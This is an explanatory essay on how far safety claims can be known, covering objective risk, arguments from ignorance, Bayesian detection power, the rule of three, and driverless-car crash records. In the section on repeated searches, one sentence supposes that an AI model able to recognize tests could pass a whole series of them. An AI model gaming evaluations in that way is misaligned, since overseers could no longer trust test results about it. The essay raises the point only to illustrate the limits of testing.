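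The problem is harder when the claim is about a chance and the event is the first of its kind, such as a new rocket's first flight, because there are no similar flights to count. One engineer may compare it with all first flights and another with all flights of rockets that use the same engine, and their figures could differ tenfold. Some philosophers think the rocket still has a definite physical tendency to fail, which both engineers are trying to estimate. Others think the chance has no single true value until somebody chooses the comparison. I don't know of an argument that settles this. But whether a seal in the rocket will leak in cold weather doesn't depend on which comparison the engineers choose.

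Some processes may also be truly random. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing about a radioactive atom determines when it will decay. Jaynes suspected that physicists had committed the mind projection fallacy by moving from "we know of no cause" to "there is no cause". Later experiments have ruled out a large family of theories with hidden causes, but not all such theories. If the usual understanding is right, no inspection could reveal whether an atom will decay in the next hour, because the outcome is not yet determined. The relevant fact is then the chance that it will decay, which depends on the kind of atom. A person can be ignorant of that chance or wrong about it, so even here, whether an object is safe is a different question from whether anyone knows that it is.

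### Slovic's denial that there is any "real risk"

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, goes further than Jaynes. In *The Psychology of risk*, he accepts that dangers are real but denies that there is any "real risk" or "objective risk" to measure. He argues that people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger and uncertainty. An engineer's estimate of the risk of a nuclear accident depends on a model full of assumptions, and the engineer must use judgment at every stage, starting with which consequences to include.

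Slovic's best example is coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much less risky measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more risky measured by deaths per employee. This can happen when each miner digs more coal. Suppose that 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year and two of them die. Later, 1,000 miners dig 2.5 million tons a year and an average of 2.1 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 0.84, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.1. Slovic notes that a government that needs a certain amount of coal may care about the first measure and a union leader about the second. In *The Risk Game*, he compares risk to a game whose rules people have to negotiate, and concludes that defining risk is "an exercise in power".

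He is right that no fact about the mines determines which measure we should use. But once the government and the union have each chosen one, neither can choose the result. The number of miners who died is the same for both, and either could get its figure wrong by miscounting. A mine owner who picks deaths per ton because it makes the mine look better misleads people about what matters to them, and they can say so only because the other figure is just as real.

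Slovic also describes an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read survival rates, such as that 68% of surgery patients survive the first year, and others read the same figures as death rates, such as that 32% die. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and the effect was as strong among physicians as among lay people. Slovic takes this as evidence of how subjective decisions about risk are. But the result is striking only because the chance of dying was the same in both descriptions, so it shows that people's feelings about a chance can change even when the chance stays the same.

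*Risk and uncertainty*, an Oxford University Press summary for engineering students, uses the term "objective risk" for how likely the harm actually is. Slovic denies that there is any such thing. In the abstract of *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), he writes that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". It is hard to see how he can accept real dangers and still deny objective risk, because some dangers are greater than others. A machine with a cracked shaft is more dangerous than one with a sound shaft, whatever anybody thinks of them. If so, how dangerous a machine is does not depend on opinion, and this seems to be all that most people mean by objective risk.

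### Should the meaning of "safe" include how much we know?

Terje Aven, a professor of risk science, thinks uncertainty is one of the main components of risk, but he disagrees with Slovic about what risk is. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger, he says it makes no sense to equate risk with people's perception of it. He accepts that the result of a risk assessment is a social construction, because analysts must make judgments to produce it, but he does not think this makes risk itself a social construction. He also thinks nobody can define safety without addressing uncertainty. His example is commercial flying, which kills roughly 0.1 to 0.5 people per million flights. When the interviewer suggests that flying is safe because the probability of harm is low and the knowledge behind it is strong, Aven agrees. A machine that nobody has studied could have a low probability of harm, but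 it would not meet the requirement for strong knowledge.

Möller, Hansson and Peterson developed a view of this kind in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). They considered four possible ingredients of safety: the severity of the harm, its probability, epistemic uncertainty, and how much control people have. They kept the first three but left out control because more control does not always make people safer, as when a badly trained operator can override a good automatic system. Since epistemic uncertainty depends on what people know, they concluded that a strictly objective concept of safety is not attainable. They proposed an "intersubjective" concept instead, which rests on the best judgment available to the experts as a group rather than on any one person's opinion. This extends Möller's argument about estimates from a year earlier.

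Two machines can have the same estimated chance of a serious accident, 1 in 10,000 per year, based on different kinds of evidence. The estimate for the old model comes from decades of records. The new model has no records, only a calculation. If the calculation is right, the machine almost never fails, but its engineers think there is a 10% probability that they have made a mistake, in which case its chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000. Their overall estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Most people would prefer the old model, and an account of safety based only on the overall estimate can't explain why.

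The distinction between being safe and being known to be safe explains why a buyer might prefer an old model to a new one that is probably safer. Suppose her threshold is a risk of 1 in 5,000. She knows that the old model meets it. The new model probably meets it by a wide margin, but there is a 10% chance that its risk is five times the threshold. She can prefer the machine she knows to be safe without saying that the other is less safe.

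*Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives an example that seems to favor the intersubjective view more strongly. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and the analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should insist on lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. I agree, but the reason for the lifeboats is that the ship might sink. If it can't, they add nothing to the passengers' safety, and if it can, they may save everyone on board. The engineer doesn't know which is true, so she is uncertain about a fact.

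Including knowledge in the meaning of "safe" also has odd consequences. If the maker of the old model lost all its records, and the engineers who remembered them retired, every machine of that model would become less safe, although none would be any more likely to hurt its owner. And when the mechanic found the crack in the buyer's shaft, she would naturally say that the machine had been unsafe all along and nobody had known, but under this definition she would have to say that it had just become unsafe.

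Some of this disagreement is about words. People who define safety in terms of evidence can still describe a machine that is sound but untested, as long as they don't call it safe. Aven himself says that justified beliefs can turn out to be wrong and that there is a gap between risk and our descriptions of it. He, Möller, Hansson and Peterson are right that nobody can observe a system's safety directly. Anyone who calls a system safe is giving an estimate, and it is fair to ask how good that estimate is.

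### Does knowledge change how safe a system is?

One might make the more practical objection that it is artificial to separate a system's safety from what people know about it, because people act on what they know, and finding a hazard is usually the first step in removing it. Once the mechanic has found the crack, the owner can replace the shaft. Engineers who know that a material can catch fire can use a fireproof one, and if they know that a boiler can build up too much pressure, they can fit a valve that lets out steam.

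But knowledge makes something safer only if somebody acts on it. If the mechanic writes "cracked" in her notebook and does nothing else, the machine is as dangerous as it was before she inspected it. Knowledge is one cause of safety, and people can have it without being safe.

Engineers can also make a system safer without knowing what threatens it. Hansson explains that when they build a bridge to carry twice its maximum load, the extra strength is meant partly to cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay may still hold the waste. The interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients from a software error in the same way.

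Knowledge can even make a system more dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 offices use a program with a little-known security flaw, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a break-in through it, for an average of one break-in a year. The program's maker then publishes the flaw together with a fix, and nine out of ten offices install it. Every attacker can now read about the flaw, so each of the 1,000 offices without the fix has a 1 in 50 chance per year of a break-in, for an average of 20 a year. Keeping quiet might still have been worse in the long run, since attackers could have found the flaw for themselves.

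In the 1,000 offices that did nothing, the program is the same after the announcement as before, but more people can now attack it, and those people are part of the setting in which it runs. The same knowledge made 9,000 offices safer and 1,000 less safe, which could not have happened if safety were simply a matter of knowing about hazards.

Believing that a system is safe can have effects of its own. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into 16 compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Hansson writes that because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. That belief was false, but a true one can also do harm. Hansson cites evidence that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so if new brakes shorten that distance by 20%,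 driving about 12% faster uses up the whole gain. A driver who knows that her car can stop in time may, because she knows it, start to drive in a way that means it no longer can.

The separation is least clear when the person who has the knowledge is part of the system. Suppose a machine pulls to the left and its operator has learned to correct for it. The machine is safer with her than with a newcomer because of what she knows, so her knowledge is a working part of the system, much like a brake. But what she knows is how the machine behaves. She may not know how often machines like hers cause accidents or whether that rate is below anyone's threshold, and her employer may never have asked. She and the machine could therefore be safe together without anyone knowing that they are.

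Because of these effects, a safety claim that was true before an announcement may be false afterward, so it needs a date and some assumption about how people will respond to it. Jaynes's argument requires a larger concession, that when a risk comes down to a chance and nobody can say which cases to compare it with, it remains open whether there is any fact for an estimate to match. There was such a fact about the hidden hazards in the Therac-25 and the Castle Bravo bomb.

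## Does finding no danger show that there is none?

At the Tyler cancer center, an AECL engineer reportedly concluded after one day of clean tests that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance, and logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. Yet a pedestrian who looks both ways, sees no cars and crosses the road reasons the same way, and is usually right, because she would have seen a car if one had been coming. The engineer had much less reason to think a day of tests would reveal the error.

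### The unstated premise

The two invalid inferences about the untested rod, from "not shown to be dangerous" to "safe" and from "not shown to be safe" to "dangerous", are mirror forms of this argument. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, treats both as arguments with a premise that the speaker has left out. Applied to a system, the first form becomes:

1. We have no reliable evidence that the system is dangerous.
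2. If it were dangerous, we could reasonably expect to have such evidence.
3. Therefore, it is not dangerous.

The mirror form has "safe" in place of "dangerous" throughout. A critic can produce some evidence or deny that anyone should have expected any. Hinton thinks most disputes will be about whether evidence should have been expected. Even when both premises are true, new evidence may overturn the conclusion.

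In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995), Walton tried to separate legitimate uses of the argument from fallacious ones. One of his legitimate examples is a thorough FBI investigation that finds nothing against a suspect. Another, which *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses, is the argument that the chemical quintozene does not harm human beings because nobody has ever proved that it does. Walton accepts this argument because scientists had done experiments on quintozene, so the conclusion rests partly on what they had learned. By contrast, a subject's absence from Aristotle's surviving books does not show that he never discussed it, because we know that some of his books are lost.

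Walton also counted a firing-range rule as an argument from ignorance: if you don't know that a gun is unloaded, assume it is loaded. Hinton objects that people who follow the rule infer only that the gun *might* be loaded. The rule is a precaution, like delaying the flight because its engine might be faulty.

### The slogan and the reply

Many scientists summarize the fallacy as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a slogan that the medical statisticians Altman and Bland applied to clinical trials in a 1995 paper of the same name. By convention, researchers call a difference between two treatments significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. When a trial finds no significant difference, people often call it "negative", as if it had shown that the treatments work equally well. Altman and Bland thought that most such trials had been too small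 to show whether the treatments differed.

A review of 71 trials without significant results found that only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments. Statisticians call this chance the power of a trial. The equivalent for a search for hazards is its detection power, the probability that the search would reveal a hazard if one were there.

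Altman and Bland's worst example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of getting a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart.

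Mistakes like this can delay a useful treatment. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients, mostly of streptokinase, only five showed a significant effect. Pooling the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the many inconclusive trials for the long delay before doctors recognized the value of streptokinase.

Others think the slogan is false. The blog post *Zvi’s Law of No Evidence* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's opposite claim, that in probability theory absence of evidence "is always evidence of absence". Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the full argument and mentions that another philosopher, Elliott Sober, applied probability to missing fossils in a similar way in 2009. Suppose a woman in a snowbound cabin wonders whether a bear has visited. Finding tracks would raise her credence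 that one has. Her credence before she looks is an average of the credences she would have after finding tracks and after finding none, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is. Since finding tracks would put her credence above that average, it must fall below the average if she looks and finds none.

Stephens says this holds only if she is not already certain about the bear, she actually looks, and tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did, given everything else she knows. If a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks were staying with her, she would find clean snow either way and learn nothing from it. Stephens also admits that the argument shows that her credence should fall, but not by how much.

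### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The hospital's safety engineer worries that the pump has a software flaw that could cause an overdose. One in five earlier designs of this type had such a flaw, and she has no other evidence about this one, so she puts the probability of a flaw at 20%. She has testers search for it. We assume they never raise a false alarm, so a pump without the flaw always passes.

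Bayes' rule gives her new credence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Her odds of a flaw are her credence that there is one divided by her credence that there isn't, or 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. After a search,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the search's result if the pump is flawed, divided by its probability if the pump is sound. If the search has a detection power of 90% and always passes a sound pump, a flawed pump passes 10% of the time, so the ratio for a clean result is 0.1. The odds that the pump is flawed then fall from 0.25 to 0.025, a credence of 0.025 / 1.025, or about 2.4%.

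Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such designs, 200 have the flaw and 800 don't. The search catches 180 of the flawed ones, so 820 designs pass, of which 20 are flawed. Weaker searches leave many more:

| Detection power | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Flawed designs among those that pass | Credence in a flaw after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |
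| 10% | 0.9 | 180 of 980 | 18.4% |
| 0% | 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

In all three cases, the testers could truthfully report "we looked and found no flaw." Even the strongest of these searches might not be enough. If the engineer wants to put the chance of a flaw at no more than 1 in 1,000, she needs a search that has about a 99.6% chance of finding a flaw if there is one.

False alarms would make little difference to what a clean result shows. If the testers wrongly flagged 20% of sound pumps, passing the 90% search would lower her credence to 3% instead of 2.4%. But an alarm would raise it only to about 53%, instead of making her certain.

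In the trial with 100 patients, a significant result had about a 5% chance if the treatments differed by the stated amount and, by the usual convention, a 5% chance if they didn't differ at all. "Not significant" therefore had a probability of about 95% either way. Its likelihood ratio was about 1, as in the bottom row of the table, so a Bayesian would agree with the statisticians that this result was no evidence that the treatments were equal.

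Medical researchers also accept the top row. In a blog post for Cochrane UK, part of an organization that reviews medical evidence, Burton writes that when studies of large numbers of patients detect no difference, researchers can conclude that a treatment does not work for practical purposes. Any remaining effect would be trivially small.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "evidence". Bayesians use it for anything that should change a credence, including a weak search that lowers the credence from 20% to 18.4%. A doctor who says "there is no evidence of harm" usually means stronger evidence than that, and may not think such a small change is worth mentioning.

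### Where detection power comes from

A search's detection power depends on the hazard. A trial that would probably reveal a 50% difference between treatments may easily miss a 10% difference. Similarly, a search good at finding flaws in the pump's dose calculation may be useless for finding flaws in its alarm.

Suppose the flaw causes an overdose with one in every 1,000 key sequences that nurses enter, and the testers pick sequences at random from real use. If they try 100, the probability of hitting a bad one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. They need to try about 2,300 to reach 90%. But suppose the overdose happens only when a nurse corrects an entry quickly, as on the Therac-25. If all the testers type slowly, as AECL's engineer did at first, they have no chance of detecting the flaw, however many sequences they try.

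The engineer may not know the detection power of her search. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the testers typed fast enough, which would make the detection power 90%, or that they didn't, which would make it zero. She should then use the average, 45%, and a clean result lowers her credence from 20% to about 12%. If someone reports a clean search without estimating its detection power, she has to guess where between 2.4% and 20% her credence should be.

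### When a proof of safety fails

The same rule applies to the mirror argument. Suppose that instead of searching for a flaw, the hospital asks mathematicians to prove that the pump's software can never command an overdose. They succeed for half of all sound designs and fail for the other half because the code is too tangled. They never succeed for a flawed design.

If the mathematicians fail to find a proof, the engineer should become more worried. They are certain to fail if the pump is flawed and have a 50% chance of failing if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Her odds that the pump is flawed rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 33%. Of the 1,000 designs, 400 sound ones and all 200 flawed ones would have no proof, so a third of the designs without a proof would be flawed.

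She has reason to be more suspicious, but nobody has found a danger, and the pump is still twice as likely to be sound as flawed. How suspicious she should be depends on how often the mathematicians can prove a sound design safe. If they succeed with 95% of sound designs, a failure raises her credence in a flaw to 83%. If the problem is so hard that they succeed with only 1%, a failure raises it to only 20.2%. If nobody could prove a system safe even if it were safe, the lack of a proof is no evidence of danger.

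Both forms of the argument can apply to the same pump without contradiction. Suppose the pump passes the 90% search and the mathematicians also fail to prove it safe. If neither result affects the probability of the other once we know whether the pump is flawed, the engineer can multiply her odds by both ratios. This gives 0.25 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.05, or a credence of about 4.8% that the pump is flawed. The clean search counts for more because it was the stronger test, dividing the odds by ten while the failed proof only doubled them.

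### When nobody has looked

*Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" can mean that explorers searched for Bigfoot and didn't find it, or that nobody searched. Only a failed search would be evidence that Bigfoot doesn't exist. Stephens makes the same point about medicines. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports doesn't even slightly support the claim that the drug has none.

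In the pump example, not looking is the same as a search with no detection power. The testers would report no flaw whether or not there was one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the engineer's credence stays at 20%. Likewise, a missing proof is not evidence of danger if no mathematician has tried to find one. Altman and Bland therefore advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all.

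The reason nobody looked can be informative, though. If manufacturers tend to avoid testing designs they have doubts about, the engineer should think a flaw more likely because this one went untested. What a manufacturer leaves out of its brochure may matter too. *'Damned by faint praise'* examines cases where weak positive information makes people think worse of something, and explains them with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for whether people expect to have heard everything relevant. If the manufacturer mentions only that the pump is quiet, a reader who would expect the brochure to include a clean overdose test may suspect that there wasn't one. That inference depends on knowing something about how manufacturers write brochures.

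### Searching again in the same way

If one search with a detection power of 90% lowers the engineer's credence to 2.4%, a second will lower it to about 0.25% only if it has a 90% chance of catching flaws that the first one missed. The chance is often lower, because whatever hid a flaw from the first search may also hide it from the second.

Suppose 180 of the 200 flawed designs have a flaw that the testers' method always reveals, and 20 have one that it never reveals. The first search still catches 90% of the flawed designs, and the engineer's credence still falls to 2.4%. But the remaining flawed designs all have the hidden flaw, so repeating the search ten times leaves her credence at 2.4%. She would learn more from a different method, such as reading the code, even if that method catches fewer flawed designs on its own. Similarly, an AI model that can recognize tests might pass a whole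 series of them because it recognizes each one.

The streptokinase trials were different because each treated new patients. Many were too small to settle anything, but together they provided information that no single trial did.

A clean search also changes which flaws the engineer should worry about. Her credence in a hidden flaw rises slightly, from 2% to 2.4%, although her credence in a flaw of either type falls from 20%. Noticing only the rise would be a mistake. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, made a similar mistake in 1942 when he called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that they were waiting to strike all at once.

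Warren's reasoning would have been partly right if small, unplanned acts of sabotage had been a serious possibility. The absence of sabotage would then have been evidence against amateur saboteurs and made a disciplined conspiracy somewhat more probable. But it would have raised the probability that there was no plot at all by at least the same factor, because people who are planning nothing also commit no sabotage. In the pump example, the probabilities of a hidden flaw and of no flaw both rise by a factor of about 1.22, the first from 2% to 2.4% and the second from 80% to 97.6%.

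### Why ignorance is not 50–50

The engineer started at 20% because she knew how often earlier designs were flawed. Without that record, she might reason that the pump is either flawed or sound, that she has no idea which, and that her credence should therefore be 50%. She would be applying what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give alternatives equal probabilities if we know of no reason to favor one of them. Keynes also warned that this rule can lead to contradictions.

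In *Problems for Probability*, Norton presents Keynes's example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so the probability of red is one half. The same reasoning gives a probability of one half for black and for blue. But the cover can be at most one of these colors, and the three probabilities add up to one and a half.

The same problem arises with the pump. If the alternatives are "flawed" and "sound", the principle gives a flaw a probability of one half. If they are "flaw in the dose calculation only", "flaw in the alarm only", "flaw in both" and "no flaw", the probability rises to three quarters, even though the engineer has learned nothing more about the pump.

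She can't always use the most detailed list of alternatives, because some quantities have no such list. Any range of their values can be divided further. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. The probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimeter or less is one half if we spread our credence evenly over lengths, but one eighth if we spread it evenly over volumes.

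The same choice could determine whether the pump looks safe. Suppose the engineer knows only that it causes an overdose between once a year and once in 100 years on average, and she wants to avoid any pump that causes one more than once in ten years. If she spreads her credence evenly over the average number of years between overdoses, from 1 to 100, the probability that the pump is too dangerous is 9/99, or about 9%. If she spreads it evenly over the average number of overdoses per year, from 0.01 to 1, the probability is 0.90/0.99, or about 91%. The two measures describe the same pumps, and her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

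Equal probabilities are reasonable for a fair coin toss because we know that the toss favors neither side. Norton accepts one idea in Keynes's principle, that we should not prefer one possibility to another without a reason. He rejects the assumption that a probability can always express this lack of preference. Someone who knows nothing about the pump has no more reason, and no less, to expect "a flaw in the dose calculation" than "a flaw in the dose calculation or the alarm". But the two can have equal probabilities only if a flaw in the alarm alone has probability zero. Norton concludes that we need some other way to represent complete ignorance.

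To decide about the pump, the engineer can still look for a record of similar designs, or she can try several starting credences and see whether the choice among them changes her decision. A clean search with a detection power of 90% lowers a 50% credence in a flaw to about 9%, a 20% credence to 2.4% and a 5% credence to about 0.5%. Colleagues who start from these figures will still disagree about how likely a flaw is, but they can agree that the search cut the odds to a tenth of what they were.

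## How much does a record without accidents prove?

Ordinary use can reveal hazards, as deliberate testing does, because a dangerous system will hurt somebody if people use it for long enough. A hospital whose infusion pumps have run for a year without an overdose therefore has some evidence that they are safe. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often nurses used the pumps and on how rare overdoses must be for the hospital to call the pumps safe.

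### The rule of three

Suppose a pump has the same chance p of causing an overdose each time a nurse uses it, and no use affects the next. The probability of n uses without an overdose is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time, and treat any larger value as ruled out. They solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

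Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications or have not yet had a disaster with it themselves. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not one of 4%.

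After 1,000 uses of the pump without an overdose, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A pump with that failure rate would cause about 3,000 overdoses in the next million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the hospital would need three million uses without an overdose.

A perfect pump would have the same record and get the same bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. Nor does it mean that the hospital's pump has a 95% probability of meeting it. If 900 of 1,000 pump designs fail in 0.3% of uses and the other 100 never fail, about 45 of the 900 will get through 1,000 uses without an overdose, along with all 100 that never fail. So 31% of the designs with clean records will be ones that fail in 0.3% of uses.

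Some statisticians object to using the bound as if it were a cautious estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose a pump has three parts, each with 1,000 clean trials. Adding the three bounds gives a failure rate of 0.9%. But if the parts' rates really added up to that, the probability of all 3,000 trials being clean would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, far below the intended 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that using such bounds in later decisions can backfire. For instance, a hospital that compares a new treatment's upper bound with an old treatment's average will tend to reject the new one merely because it is new. The paper recommends using everything known about the risk instead.

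### One failure in a billion hours

Airliners have to meet a much stricter standard. The figure engineers quote most often is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend it as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system with that failure rate would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

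By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

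The obstacle is the number of trials, not the number of hours. A flight control computer takes new readings ten times a second and could fail on any of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system had to respond only once a month, and each trial took a tenth of a second to run, testers could reach the same standard in 16 days. Few systems that control machinery in real time meet these conditions.

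Meeting the airliner standard by fixing each fault as it appears can still take far too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of its inputs at the first stage of debugging and on less than 0.1% five fixes later. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only way they see to rule this out from the program's behavior is to run the repaired version for a long time.

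Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person who starts out knowing almost nothing about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. If she spreads her credence evenly over possible failure rates, the probability that the program will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, she should therefore give the program a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. She would need a record of a billion clean hours to give it a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

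The answer depends on how she represents her ignorance, as with the principle of indifference. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the probability from one half to about 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over such choices, but choosing a different prior of this kind cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Someone who wants even odds of a million more hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed, before the test began, that the system would run that long without failing.

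Such reliable systems may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from many switches in actual use. Even if the switches were that reliable on their first day, testing could not have shown it.

### What driverless cars' mileage now shows

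Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that people drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are better than people by 20%, if they are, the company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

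That calculation is for deaths, but Kalra and Paddock also did it for injuries and crashes. They found the company could show that its fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. The fleet could drive either distance in about two months or less.

Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The project, now called Waymo, had reached 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

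| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If the cars were no safer than people, the probability of so few crashes would be less than one in a billion billion. Luck can't explain that gap, but an unfair comparison could. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and it has to correct for the many human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered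 56.7 million miles.

An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, they had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

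A record can be strong evidence, even if it includes accidents, when the harm is fairly common and the conditions stay much the same. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, and having that many lets people estimate the rate more precisely. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

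In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That title now looks out of date for injuries on the streets where Waymo has driven most, but it still seems right for deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and doesn't report them separately.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's web page, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026 and says that nobody has proved what caused them. With three deaths, Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 710 million miles. Three fatal crashes in 271 million miles are compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles,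 or from about a fifth of the 2013 human figure to three times that figure. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts deaths, not crashes, and includes freeways.

The much lower rate of serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also reports that in simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. It is reasonable to bet that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. But the mileage alone doesn't prove this, and a rare fault could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

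The human standard can also change. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that new cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. Comparing a company's new fleet with all human drivers therefore makes the company look better. In a paper for a vehicle safety conference, Scanlon gives the American death rate in 1976 as 3.35 per 100 million miles. About 90 million miles without a death would have been enough to match that rate.

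Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. So nobody outside the other companies can work out how often their cars crash.

### When the system or its surroundings change

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but companies update their software and move into new places. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. Suppose the current release had driven the last 20 million of them without a death. Taken alone, those miles would rule out only a death rate above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The older miles are relevant if the releases are similar, but someone has to argue that they are. Waymo defends pooling miles across releases as normal practice in vehicle research, because smaller samples would show less, and relies on a separate safety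 review to judge each new release.

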